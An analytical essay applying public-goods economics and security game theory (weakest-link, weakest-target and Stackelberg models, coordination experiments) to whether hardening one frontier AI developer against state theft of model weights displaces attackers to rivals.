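# Weakest-link security among frontier AI developers: would hardening one lab send state attackers to another?

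## What makes one AI developer's security depend on its rivals'?

Security has a weakest link when several parties guard similar valuables separately, so that a thief has to get past only one of them. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable so far, may be in this position. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all hold such models, and each runs its own security. A foreign government that wants such a model may not care much whose it gets. If so, it could get what it wants by breaking into the least secure company, however well the others were protected. One company's spending on defence would then benefit the public less than the company itself, and might send the attackers to a rival. This reasoning is plausible, but its assumptions about thieves, models and defences may be wrong.

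### What a thief would take

A frontier AI model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple, connected computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using examples. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them can run the model.

Copying a model is much cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American policy research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also used an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). Besides the weights, a thief would need computers to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the network. RAND thought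 the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might be able to work it out from them. The defender's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a thief has to move a great deal of data without being noticed.

State attackers (government agencies, or groups working for them, that break into organisations to steal or sabotage) could use a stolen model in several ways. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, concentrates on models that can do AI research by themselves. A company with such a model might gain more from using it in-house than from selling access to it, and a state that stole it could speed up its own AI programme. The draft's threat model is based on a judgement about motives, not on observed thefts.

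Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post which Banerjee admits to having written in haste, gives a more sceptical list of reasons for theft. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The weights would also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. That leaves misuse with the safeguards removed (for mass surveillance or weapons development, for example), sale to other states, and early access to an unreleased model. Banerjee sees decent value in early access if the model greatly speeds up AI research. A model already on the market is worth less to a thief, since free alternatives exist. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best ones that anyone can download.

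A developer also cannot delete a stolen copy of its model's weights, and it may not notice the theft, because its own file stays in place. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and repair flaws, but it can do none of this for a copy held elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about weights that developers publish on purpose. Hosting sites can take the files down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep and share them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

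Those were leaks. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. That is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How strong the attackers are

RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reuses the scale.

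| Level | Attack it should stop | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professional but opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | OC3, organised crime and insiders | Ten professionals, several months; or one insider with access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
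| SL4 | OC4, standard state operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, a handful of times |

The assurances get weaker at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations in the top class, OC5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", but the task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

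RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 operations are rare. A state choosing between targets can therefore run OC4 operations against every frontier developer and has to ration only its OC5 operations. Bengio and colleagues report that protection also varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to withstanding criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly the OC3 row of the scale, while others have made no public commitment.

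### Three ways to add up protection

In economics, a public good is a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from anyone. Street lighting is one example. Safety from the misuse of a stolen AI model is another, since people who did nothing to prevent the theft are as safe as those who did. Public goods differ in how the efforts of a group's members combine. Here, *x* is what each member contributes and *G* is the benefit they all get.

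Under the sum rule, *G* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. When neighbours pick litter off a beach, for example, an hour from one is as good as an hour from another.

Under the maximum rule, *G* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and economists call this a best-shot good. For example, a group of walkers finds its way as well as its best map allows, and a second, poorer map adds nothing.

A good that follows the minimum rule, *G* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), is a weakest-link good. Suppose three landowners each build the stretch of a dike that crosses their own land, to heights of three metres, three metres and one metre. The dike keeps out floods of up to one metre. Adding a metre to either of the higher stretches protects nobody further, but if the owner of the low stretch adds a metre, the dike protects all three from floods of up to two metres.

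The minimum rule also applies within a single company. RAND warned that extra spending against one kind of attack, such as malicious code, does not make up for a gap in another, such as bribery of staff or physical entry. A thief needs only one of these routes. Layers of defence on the same route combine differently, because a thief must get through all of them, and one layer that holds can save the weights. RAND accordingly asks for four independent layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. Rival developers resemble separate routes more than layers, because a thief does not have to get through one company's defences to reach another's weights.

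A burglar who sees an alarm on one house can try the house next door, whereas floodwater presses on every stretch of a dike at once. When an attack moves from a protected target to another one because of the protection, this is called displacement. It means that a developer's defences may harm its rivals, rather than merely fail to help them.

### The argument in four steps

The case for treating frontier developers as links in one chain runs as follows.

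1. Several developers hold weights of comparable ability.
2. One successful theft is enough, because a thief with one copy has little need of a second.
3. Attackers can compare the developers' defences before they choose where to strike.
4. So the least protected developer sets the risk for all.

Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer, reached a similar conclusion in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), where it called security a "collective-action problem".

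The gaps between rival models on standard tests are the obvious evidence of how comparable their abilities are, but those tests cover models that outsiders can use. If the best reason to steal is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, few companies may hold one, and at some moments only one may. That company's security would then matter regardless of its rivals'. A state may also have easier ways to get part of what it wants. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, three American agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had drawn billions of tokens out of American models for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation copies some of a model's ability without taking its weights, so it can make theft less valuable even if security stays the same.

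The claim that one theft is enough is most convincing for a state that only wants to use a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a stolen weight file gives immediate capability with no further research. A state that wants to build its own models also needs algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind the training. It has reason to break into several companies, because these insights may add up. One developer's trick for cleaning data and another's for training could be worth more together than either alone. The best available test is past espionage, notably Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme, and the theft of military data from subcontractors of American defence firms. The question in each case is how much of what the spies wanted they got through one weak partner.

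Attackers see some differences between developers, such as published commitments, but they see much less of the internal controls that decide whether a break-in succeeds. A company may also do better or worse than it promises. What an attacker can observe strongly affects the results of mathematical models in which a state picks among targets. It has also strongly affected how well visible and hidden devices prevent crime.

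Even when a state attacks every developer, the weakest one's security matters most if it is much easier to steal from than the rest. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack would succeed 5% of the time against each of two developers and 40% of the time against a third. An attacker who tries only the weakest succeeds 40% of the time. One who tries all three, with independent results, gets at least one model with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60), or about 46%. If one of the strong developers halves its risk to 2.5%, the chance of success falls to about 44% for the attacker who tries all three and stays at 40% for the one who tries only the weakest. If the weak developer halves its risk to 20% instead, those chances fall to about 28% and 20%, respectively.

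The conclusion also requires that differences in protection matter to the attacker. If RAND's most pessimistic experts are right, an OC5 operation would get through anywhere, and the least protected developer would be no more of a liability than the others. If all developers could stop a given class of attacker, the weakest would again add little risk. The argument applies between these extremes, where some companies could repel an operation that others could not. Studies of burglars, terrorists and hackers test the conclusion's claim about displacement by showing whether attackers move on after one target is hardened.

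### Three different losses

"The risk for all" covers three losses that fall on different people.

The victim loses exclusive use of a model it paid hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft can threaten a developer's business. If Banerjee is right that thieves would struggle to sell access, the commercial damage might be smaller than one would expect from the cost of training.

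A theft from one developer also harms its rivals, even though nobody broke into their systems. It may let a foreign competitor match them when it could not before. The agenda warns that a theft could erase years of advantage, and part of that advantage is theirs. Rivals may also gain if customers leave the victim for them.

The public's loss comes from what the thief does with the model: misuse without safeguards, a weaker national position and, according to the agenda, a more hurried race between countries. If the companies' models are comparable, this loss is about the same whichever company is robbed.

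Suppose a developer's new defences turn away a state attacker, which then steals from a rival instead. The developer has avoided a loss, so from its own point of view the money was well spent. The rival now bears that loss, and the public is about as badly off as it would have been without the new defences, unless switching targets delayed the attacker or made it more likely to fail. A company that sets its security budget by its own balance sheet counts its own avoided loss in full, but has little commercial reason to count the effects on its rival and the public.

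## Why do groups under-protect when the least careful member sets the result?

How much less a company spends on security than would be best for everyone depends on how the companies' efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules, in which the result depends on the sum, the maximum or the minimum of everyone's efforts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* later applied these rules to computer security. In both comparisons the whole group depends on one system, which holds or fails for everybody, and neither includes an attacker who chooses among several targets.

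### Who sets the level of effort

In Varian's model, member *i* of a group makes an effort *x*ᵢ, and each unit costs *c*ᵢ. The efforts combine into one amount, *F*, which is their sum, their maximum or their minimum. The system works with probability *P*(*F*), which rises with *F* in ever smaller steps. A working system is worth *v*ᵢ to member *i*, whose expected payoff is therefore

*v*ᵢ*P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

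A member who can raise *F* alone will keep raising it until the next unit's cost equals its benefit, which happens when *v*ᵢ*P*′(*F*) = *c*ᵢ. Here *P*′(*F*) is the rate at which extra *F* raises the chance of success. The member's target is the *F* that solves this equation, and it rises with *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, the ratio of benefit to cost.

Suppose companies A and B guard a shared secret. Losing it would cost A $100 million and B $25 million, and each pays $1 million per unit of effort. If *F* units of effort keep the secret safe with probability *P*(*F*) = *F*/(1 + *F*), four units give an 80% chance and nine units give 90%. The targets are then nine units for A and four for B.

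Under the sum rule, A makes all nine units of effort. B free rides and makes none, because A already provides more protection than B would provide alone. Varian shows that in his model the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always makes all the effort under this rule. He gets the same result under the maximum rule.

Under the minimum rule, extra protection from A cannot make up for a shortfall by B. If B stops at four units, a fifth from A costs $1 million and adds no protection, so A stops at four as well. B has no reason to go past four whatever A does. The member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the highest level of protection the group can sustain voluntarily.

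The group may not even reach that level. If A expects B to make only two units of effort, A will make two, and B will do the same if it expects two from A. Neither can then do better alone, since more effort would be wasted and less would weaken the protection of both. This is a Nash equilibrium, as is every other equal pair of efforts from zero to four units, although both companies would prefer four. A result of two is a failure to coordinate rather than free riding, because a company that does less loses protection too.

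| Rule | What A and B do separately | What is best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A makes 9 units, B none | 10.2 units in total |
| Maximum | A makes 9 units, B none | 10.2 units by one company |
| Minimum | Equal efforts, anywhere from 0 to 4 units | 6.9 units each |

Raising both efforts from 4 to 6.9 units would leave A $4.4 million better off and B $1.1 million worse off. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) describes this conflict, in which one member can gain only at the other's expense when effort is between their two targets. A could still get B to agree to the increase by paying it between $1.1 million and $4.4 million.

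That conflict arises because A and B differ. Varian shows that when all members are identical, the highest equilibrium under the minimum rule is also the best level for the group, whatever its size. When members differ, larger groups do worse because they are more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive. For example, adding a third company with only $9 million at stake would cut the highest equilibrium from four units to two.

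Under-protection gets worse when outsiders also bear losses. If a theft would cost people outside A and B another $75 million, the best level for everyone would be nine units of protection at each company. Even identical companies would then protect too little, because they would not count the outsiders' losses.

Moving first can help. If B can see that A has made four units of effort, B will match it, and A knows this in advance. Varian proves that when members move in turn under the minimum rule, only the highest equilibrium survives. Under the sum rule, taking turns never improves protection and may reduce it, because the first member can do nothing and leave the work to the next. A frontier developer could therefore get its rivals to protect more by acting first, but only up to the target of the least motivated rival, and only if that rival can see what it has done.

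Liability law can change the level of effort that companies aim for. Varian compares strict liability, under which a member pays for harm however careful it was, with negligence, under which it pays only if it fell short of a set standard of care. He finds that strict liability does not in general produce the best effort under the minimum rule. In the example, a negligence standard of 6.9 units would produce it. If B fell below that standard, it would have to cover A's $100 million loss as well as its own $25 million, so it would weigh both losses against its own costs alone. Lower equilibria would still exist, but the standard would give each company a definite level to expect from the other.

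### What happened in the laboratory

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules on people. When participants took turns, the results strongly confirmed the theory, with the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. When they chose simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome.

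The best-known test of the minimum rule is a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, with students at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes it in detail. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, then learned the lowest choice in the group and played again. In each round a player earned

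$0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60.

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. As in Varian's model with identical members, the same outcome was best for everyone.

Groups of 14 to 16 people did not reach the best outcome, in which everyone chooses 7. Their first choices varied widely, and within ten rounds 72% of the players had dropped to 1. Pairs with the same payoffs did much better when the same two people stayed together, and 90% of those players reached 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

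The players in the large groups understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 96% of them chose 7, the highest effort, by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% dropped to 1, the lowest, within five rounds. If companies behave similarly, a temporary subsidy for security might raise standards only while it lasts.

Crawford's explanation is that players are uncertain about what the others will do, and that this uncertainty grows with the size of the group. Suppose a player believes that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 then earns a certain $0.70, and choosing 7 earns at least as much on average only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose 7. In a pair, the player needs to be 50% sure of the other person. If the others choose independently, the player needs to be 84% sure of each of them in a group of five, and about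 93% sure in a group of ten.

There are perhaps five to ten frontier developers, a number between the pairs and the large groups. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* compiles results from several versions of the same game, including some with group sizes close to this range.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five |
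|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

These figures suggest that six to nine players are already too many to coordinate well. But they cover only 17 groups of that size, whose members could not talk to one another, whereas frontier developers can talk and deal with each other for years.

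Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed later experiments and found that many changes help groups coordinate, including letting members say what they intend to do, showing them everyone's choices, raising the rewards for success, lowering the cost of effort and playing more rounds. They concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. That may be too optimistic for groups of this size, since several of the results they cite come from two-person games, and Weber points to studies in which large groups struggled even when they could talk.

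Developers also have less information than the players in these games, who heard the experimenter announce the lowest effort after each round. Nobody publishes the security level of the weakest developer, and a company cannot easily tell whether a rival has kept its promises.

Adding members gradually and showing them the group's past results may help too. Weber started with pairs and added players, mostly one at a time, until there were 12. In nine groups, newcomers had seen the results of all earlier rounds. Five of these groups kept their lowest effort at 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of the five kept it at 7. In three other groups, newcomers had not seen the results, and the lowest effort fell to 1 by the time eight people were playing. It also fell to 1 in all five groups that started with 12.

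Another option is to charge for entry. In *Asset Markets as an Equilibrium Selection Mechanism*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play a related game, in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its minimum. They found that the price gave players information about which outcome to expect. Paying for a demanding outside audit might work the same way among developers, since a company would be unlikely to buy one if it expected the others to do little about security.

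Two or three developers could therefore agree on a standard, prove to each other that they meet it and admit others who have seen the proof. This plan is weaker than Weber's experiment suggests, because his newcomers had no effect on the group until they joined. A developer outside the agreement already holds weights that a thief could take, so its security affects the group from the start.

### When a breach can spread

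Two companies with separate systems may still depend on each other's security if a breach can pass between them, for example through a contractor with access to both. Economists call this interdependent security, and *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) offers a general model of it. An example with invented numbers shows how investment by a few companies can lead the rest to invest.

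In a hypothetical group of six companies, each would lose $1 billion from a breach. Each can pay $100 million to remove a 20% chance of a direct break-in. Every unprotected rival adds a separate 20% chance of a breach that spreads to the company, which the company's own protection cannot stop. If a company can lose its secret only once, protection helps only when no breach spreads from a rival. With *k* unprotected rivals, protection is worth 0.2 × 0.8ᵏ × $1 billion.

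When nobody else invests, *k* is 5 and protection is worth about $66 million, so no company buys it. If one company invests, protection is worth $82 million to each of the others, which is still too little. If two invest, it is worth $102 million to each of the remaining four, and all of them buy it. Once everyone has invested, protection is worth $200 million to each company, so nobody wants to drop out. This pattern, called tipping, offers more hope than a strict minimum rule, under which five companies gain nothing from investing if the sixth does not.

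The result depends on how easily breaches spread. If each unprotected rival adds a 2% chance of a breach spreading, instead of 20%, protection is worth $181 million even when no rival invests. Every company would then buy it at $100 million and none would at $250 million, whatever the others did. Tipping could matter only at prices between $181 million and $200 million. Unless shared suppliers or contractors link frontier developers closely, the 2% case may be closer to reality. If so, a few companies that invested first would persuade few others to follow just by lowering the risk of a spreading breach.

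### How far the theory fits AI developers

Players in the laboratory had identical payoffs, but developers differ in size, wealth and exposure. A large company usually has more revenue at stake than a small one, so it aims for stronger security. Its security costs are harder to predict, because it can spread the salaries of a security team over more income but has more staff, offices and machines to protect. The smallest developer is therefore not necessarily the weakest. Security also depends on beliefs, since a company that thinks no state is interested in its model will act as if it had little to lose.

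Varian's formula doesn't account well for differences in wealth. In it, members make any effort whose benefit exceeds its cost, whether or not they have the money. Varian treats the effects of income as secondary, but notes that economists who study military alliances such as NATO give them more weight. A young AI company might agree that strong protection is worth the price and still be unable to pay for it. Shared tools or a subsidy would help it more than a fine would.

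Developers also know little about each other's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study a weakest-link good where each contributor knows only their own cost. Even when contributors are identical before they learn their costs, the model has several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient. Varian's reassuring result for identical members therefore doesn't hold under these conditions.

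Varian also models an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's is lower, it keeps attacking, and the defender has to make its greatest possible effort. A state that wants a model badly enough to mount an OC5 operation could push some developers to their limit, though a developer with more to lose might still deter the same state.

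The minimum rule may be too strict if a thief tries every developer. Hirshleifer allowed for intermediate cases, in which the lowest contribution has the largest weight and higher ones have less. Some kinds of protection may not follow the minimum rule at all. For example, if one developer detects a new attack and warns the rest, its effort works more like a best-shot good.

The main difference between separate developers and the shared system in Varian's model is who bears the loss. A theft hurts the robbed developer more than its rivals, so each developer has a reason to protect itself better than the least careful one, in the hope that the attacker will go elsewhere. Members of a weakest-link group lack that motive. In a weakest-target game, where the attacker hits only the least protected party, this motive can drive up spending even when the extra spending does little for the group's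 safety.

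## How would a state choose which developer to attack?

A state that wants to steal a frontier model can weigh how likely a theft is to succeed at each developer and how much that developer's weights would be worth. Game theorists study this kind of choice with Stackelberg security games, in which defenders commit to their protections and the attacker observes them before picking the best target. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) cite three American uses of such models in *Multidefender Security Games*: scheduling dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, assigning federal air marshals to flights, and planning Coast Guard boat patrols.

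In each of these examples one organisation guards all the targets, so it gains nothing by pushing an attacker from one target to another of equal value, whereas a developer gains by pushing an attacker to a rival.

### A state with three targets

Suppose developer *i*'s weights are worth *V*ᵢ to the state, and an operation against that developer succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ and costs *k*ᵢ. The expected gain from attacking it is

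*p*ᵢ*V*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ.

The state attacks the developer with the highest expected gain, or nobody if no gain is above zero. Because the developers move first, they can predict which developer, if any, the state would attack under any set of protections.

In an invented example, a state's attempt to steal model weights would succeed with probability 0.5 against developer A, 0.6 against B and 0.7 against C. The weights are worth 100, 100 and 90 to the state, and the example ignores the cost of operations for now. The state's expected gains are 50, 60 and 63, so it attacks C. Each unit a developer spends on security cuts the probability of theft from that developer by 0.1. The table compares three ways of spending six units.

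| Units spent by A, B, C | State's expected gain from A, B, C | Target | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 50, 60, 63 | C | 70% |
| 4, 0, 2 | 10, 60, 45 | B | 60% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 30, 40, 45 | C | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 40, 40, 36 | A or B | 40% |

If A spends four units and C spends two, the state attacks B and gains 60, only slightly less than before. The result would be the same if C spent one unit and A spent nothing, because that is enough to make B the best target. The other five units don't benefit the public. Splitting the six units equally does better but leaves C exposed. The best split gives the most to C, which started with the weakest protection, and the least to A.

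A planner who controlled all three developers' budgets would harden the most attractive target until it was no more attractive than the next, then harden both so that they stayed equally attractive. A's spending cannot reduce the state's gain until B and C have spent three units between them.

The weakest link in this game is the developer that offers the state the best combination of access and value. It is the least protected developer only when the models are close substitutes. C has the weakest security in the example, but if its weights were worth less than about 86 to the state, B would be the better target from the start. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) makes the same point about cyberattacks in general. A moderately vulnerable bank may attract more attackers than an easy victim with little to steal.

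### Who bears the loss

Suppose a theft from any of the three developers costs that developer $500 million and the rest of the world another $2 billion. The developers start with no extra security spending, and whichever one the state is about to attack buys one unit.

| Who buys a unit | Where the attack moves | Chance of a theft | Buyer's own saving | Saving for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
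| C | From C to B | From 70% to 60% | $350 million | $250 million |
| B | From B to C | Stays at 60% | $300 million | Nothing |
| C again | From C to A or B | From 60% to 50% | $300 million | $250 million |

When C buys its first unit, its expected loss falls from $350 million to zero, but B's rises from zero to $300 million. Outsiders gain only because B is slightly harder to rob than C was. B's purchase then sends the state back to C, which is now exactly as easy to rob as B had been, so B saves $300 million and nobody else gains.

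A developer's own loss depends on whether the state picks it, while the public's loss depends on how well the state does against its best target. When the developers' models are similar, the best target is the least protected developer.

This mismatch can also make developers spend too little. If a theft cost outsiders $10 billion, C's first unit would be worth $1.05 billion to everyone together but still only $350 million to C. At a price of $400 million, C would not buy it, though the public would want it to. With these theft probabilities, C's incentive is too strong when outsiders lose less than $3 billion and too weak when they lose more. The case for public intervention therefore depends heavily on how much harm a stolen model would do, which nobody has measured.

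### A race to avoid being last

The purchases in the example could continue, because whoever is next in line has a reason to buy another unit. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) named a simple form of this contest the weakest-target game. Each of *N* players chooses a level of protection *e* between 0 and 1, at a price of *b* per unit. An attack comes with probability *p*. If it does, the player with the lowest protection loses *L*, and everyone with more protection escapes. Players can also insure themselves, for example by keeping backups. Developers hardly have that option for stolen weights, since a backup does not restore exclusive use, so the version of the game in which insurance is too expensive to buy fits them best.

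Grossklags and colleagues show that players cannot settle on fixed levels of protection. Nobody wants to be more than slightly above the lowest player, because further protection would be wasted. The lowest player can then escape attack by moving slightly above everyone else, and the new lowest player does the same. Eventually protection costs more than the loss it avoids, so someone does better to spend nothing and accept the theft. Everyone else can then cut back too, and protection levels start rising again.

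There is an equilibrium if players choose their levels at random. The probability that a given player's protection is above *e* is then

(1 − *be*/*pL*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

This distribution makes every level in its range equally attractive. A player who spends nothing is sure to have the lowest protection and expects to lose *pL*, so every other level in the range must also have an expected loss of *pL*, including the spending itself. On average, each player is therefore as badly off as if it were certain to be the victim.

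When full protection would cost at least as much as the expected loss, the formula implies that players spend (*N* − 1)/*N* of that loss on average. Three developers facing a certain attack and a loss of $500 million would spend an average of about $333 million each, or $1 billion in total, and the thief would still take one of their models. With ten developers, the average rises to $450 million.

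In this version no amount of protection prevents the theft, so all the spending is wasted. A planner would have one player make no effort and the others make a tiny effort. Grossklags and colleagues suggest using a decoy computer, or honeypot, as the victim. A decoy would suit AI developers much better than sacrificing a real developer, because the state would get only a worthless file.

In another version of the model, the attacker can fail. Its chance of success against the weakest player is 1 − *e*, where *e* is that player's level of protection. If protection is no more expensive than insurance, the only possible equilibrium in fixed levels is full protection for everyone. A planner would choose that outcome only if protecting all *N* players cost less than insuring one of them.

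Which version applies to frontier developers depends on the attacker. RAND judged in 2024 that developers could not yet reach SL5, so an OC5 operation may be close to the attacker who always succeeds. A security race between developers would then mostly decide whose model the state took. Good defences can work against OC4 operations, so a race might reduce theft by those attackers.

### Too much protection or too little

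Lou and colleagues examine the second kind of race, in which defences can stop an attack. In their simplest model, each of *n* defenders owns one target. Full protection costs *c*, and the victim of a successful attack loses *v*. Each defender chooses the probability that its target is protected. The attacker observes these probabilities and strikes the target with the lowest one, breaking ties at random.

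When *v* is at least *c*, the only equilibrium is full protection for every defender, because at any lower shared level each defender could avoid the attack entirely by protecting itself slightly more. Full protection for all is best for the group only when *v* is at least *nc*, since the group pays for *n* sets of defences to prevent one theft. Between *c* and *nc*, the defenders protect too much. When *v* is below *c*, there is no equilibrium, and the closest approximation is for each defender to have protection with probability *v*/*c*.

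Those results count only the defenders' losses. If a theft also costs outsiders *h*, full protection is best for everyone when *v* + *h* is at least *nc*. With five developers, a $500 million loss to the victim and a $4 billion loss to outsiders, full protection is best when *c* is at most $900 million.

| Cost of full protection, per developer | What the five do separately | Best for the five alone | Best when outsiders count |
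|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Full protection | Full protection | Full protection |
| $300 million | Full protection | None | Full protection |
| $600 million | Protection with probability 83% | None | Full protection |

In the middle row, the five developers spend $1.5 billion to avoid a loss of $500 million, which is wasteful for them but worthwhile for the public. Rivalry pushes them towards what outsiders want, although none of them takes outsiders into account. In the bottom row, the race ends too early and the developers protect too little. Developers are therefore most likely to overspend when protection is cheap enough for each of them to race but the wider harm from theft is modest, and they risk spending too little when protection is expensive and the wider harm is large.

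Models with a single defender usually assume that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one the defender would prefer. Lou and colleagues show that this assumption fails with two defenders. If neither protects its target, each may conclude that the attacker will choose the other's, and both may see no need to spend anything on protection. Executives at rival developers could make the same mistake, each believing that a state would find the other company more interesting.

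Protecting one target can also make others safer if a breach there could spread to them. Lou and colleagues simulated networks of 64 targets divided among different numbers of defenders. Separate defenders tended to protect too much when breaches seldom spread, especially if there were many defenders, and mostly too little when breaches spread easily. The shortfall was largest with a moderate number of defenders, while spending came close to the best level in some networks with many defenders. But in models of real power networks, too much protection was the main problem even when breaches spread fairly easily.

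A defender that owns several targets has a reason to hold back on strengthening any one of them, because the attacker may move to another. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in several data centres faces this problem on a small scale. It has the right incentives to divide its budget among its own sites, but not to consider its rivals' sites.

### When developers do not know what the state wants

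Developers may not know how much a state values each model's weights, although the discussion so far has assumed that everyone does. A state may prefer one model for its skill at writing malicious code, another for its grasp of a language, or the one its own engineers know best. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) studies defenders who are uncertain about an attacker's preferences, and an earlier summary with the same title (Bier, 2005) explains the policy implications.

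In the model, the attacker knows how much it values each target and observes the defences, while the defenders know only how likely each set of values is. Hardening one target makes an attack on the others more likely, but not certain.

Suppose an attack would succeed 60% of the time against developer B and 70% of the time against developer C, and each model's worth to the state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The state attacks C with a probability of about 57%. If C halves its chance of losing its weights when attacked to 35%, the probability that the state attacks C falls to about 29%. C's overall risk of theft drops from 40% to 10%, while B's rises from 26% to about 43%. B's increase offsets over half of C's reduction, and the chance that one of them loses its weights falls from 66% to 53%.

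If both models had the same known value, C's improvement would certainly have moved the attack to B, and the overall chance of theft would have fallen only from 70% to 60%. Uncertainty about the state's preferences therefore makes a developer's defences more valuable to the public, because some states will want that developer's model even when it is harder to steal.

Displacement still leads separate defenders to spend more than a single decision-maker would. Bier calls the result a "security race" and notes that it can happen without any defender wishing harm on the others, as long as each cares much less about the others' losses than about its own. She suggests that an insurer could reduce the problem, because a company that insures many targets bears the loss whichever one is attacked. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise be unwilling to reward measures that only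 moved a theft from one client to another.

Even a single planner who sets security for every developer may want to leave one less secure than it could be. If an attacking state were choosing between a developer with a highly dangerous model and one with a fairly harmless model, excellent security at the second could push the state towards the first. Bier shows that the planner might then prefer to weaken security at the less dangerous target, even if doing so saved no money. Few governments would order a company to lower its defences, but they could direct subsidies to the developer whose model would do more damage if stolen.

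The value of defending a target also depends on how many targets there are. As the number of identical targets grows, a planner should eventually protect none of them, because each is so unlikely to be the one attacked. Separate owners may keep spending on protection anyway, and their total spending can grow without limit. Defence works best when there are few valuable targets, as is the case with frontier developers for now. That would be less true if companies just behind the frontier came to hold models that a state would readily take instead.

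### What the state sees and what an attack costs

The game assumes that the state can observe how well each developer protects its weights, but small errors in the state's estimates would change its choice. In the three-developer example, C is the best target only if the state believes the theft probability at C is above about 67%. If the true figure is 70% but the state estimates 66%, it attacks B instead.

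If the state could not see any defences and assumed the three developers were equally hard to steal from, it would attack A or B, whose weights are worth more, and not the least protected developer. A's spending on security would also help the public, because it would make an attack on A less likely to succeed and would not send the state elsewhere. Bier adds that a thoughtful attacker will guess at hidden protections from what it knows of a defender's priorities and budget, so hiding them may reduce displacement without ending it.

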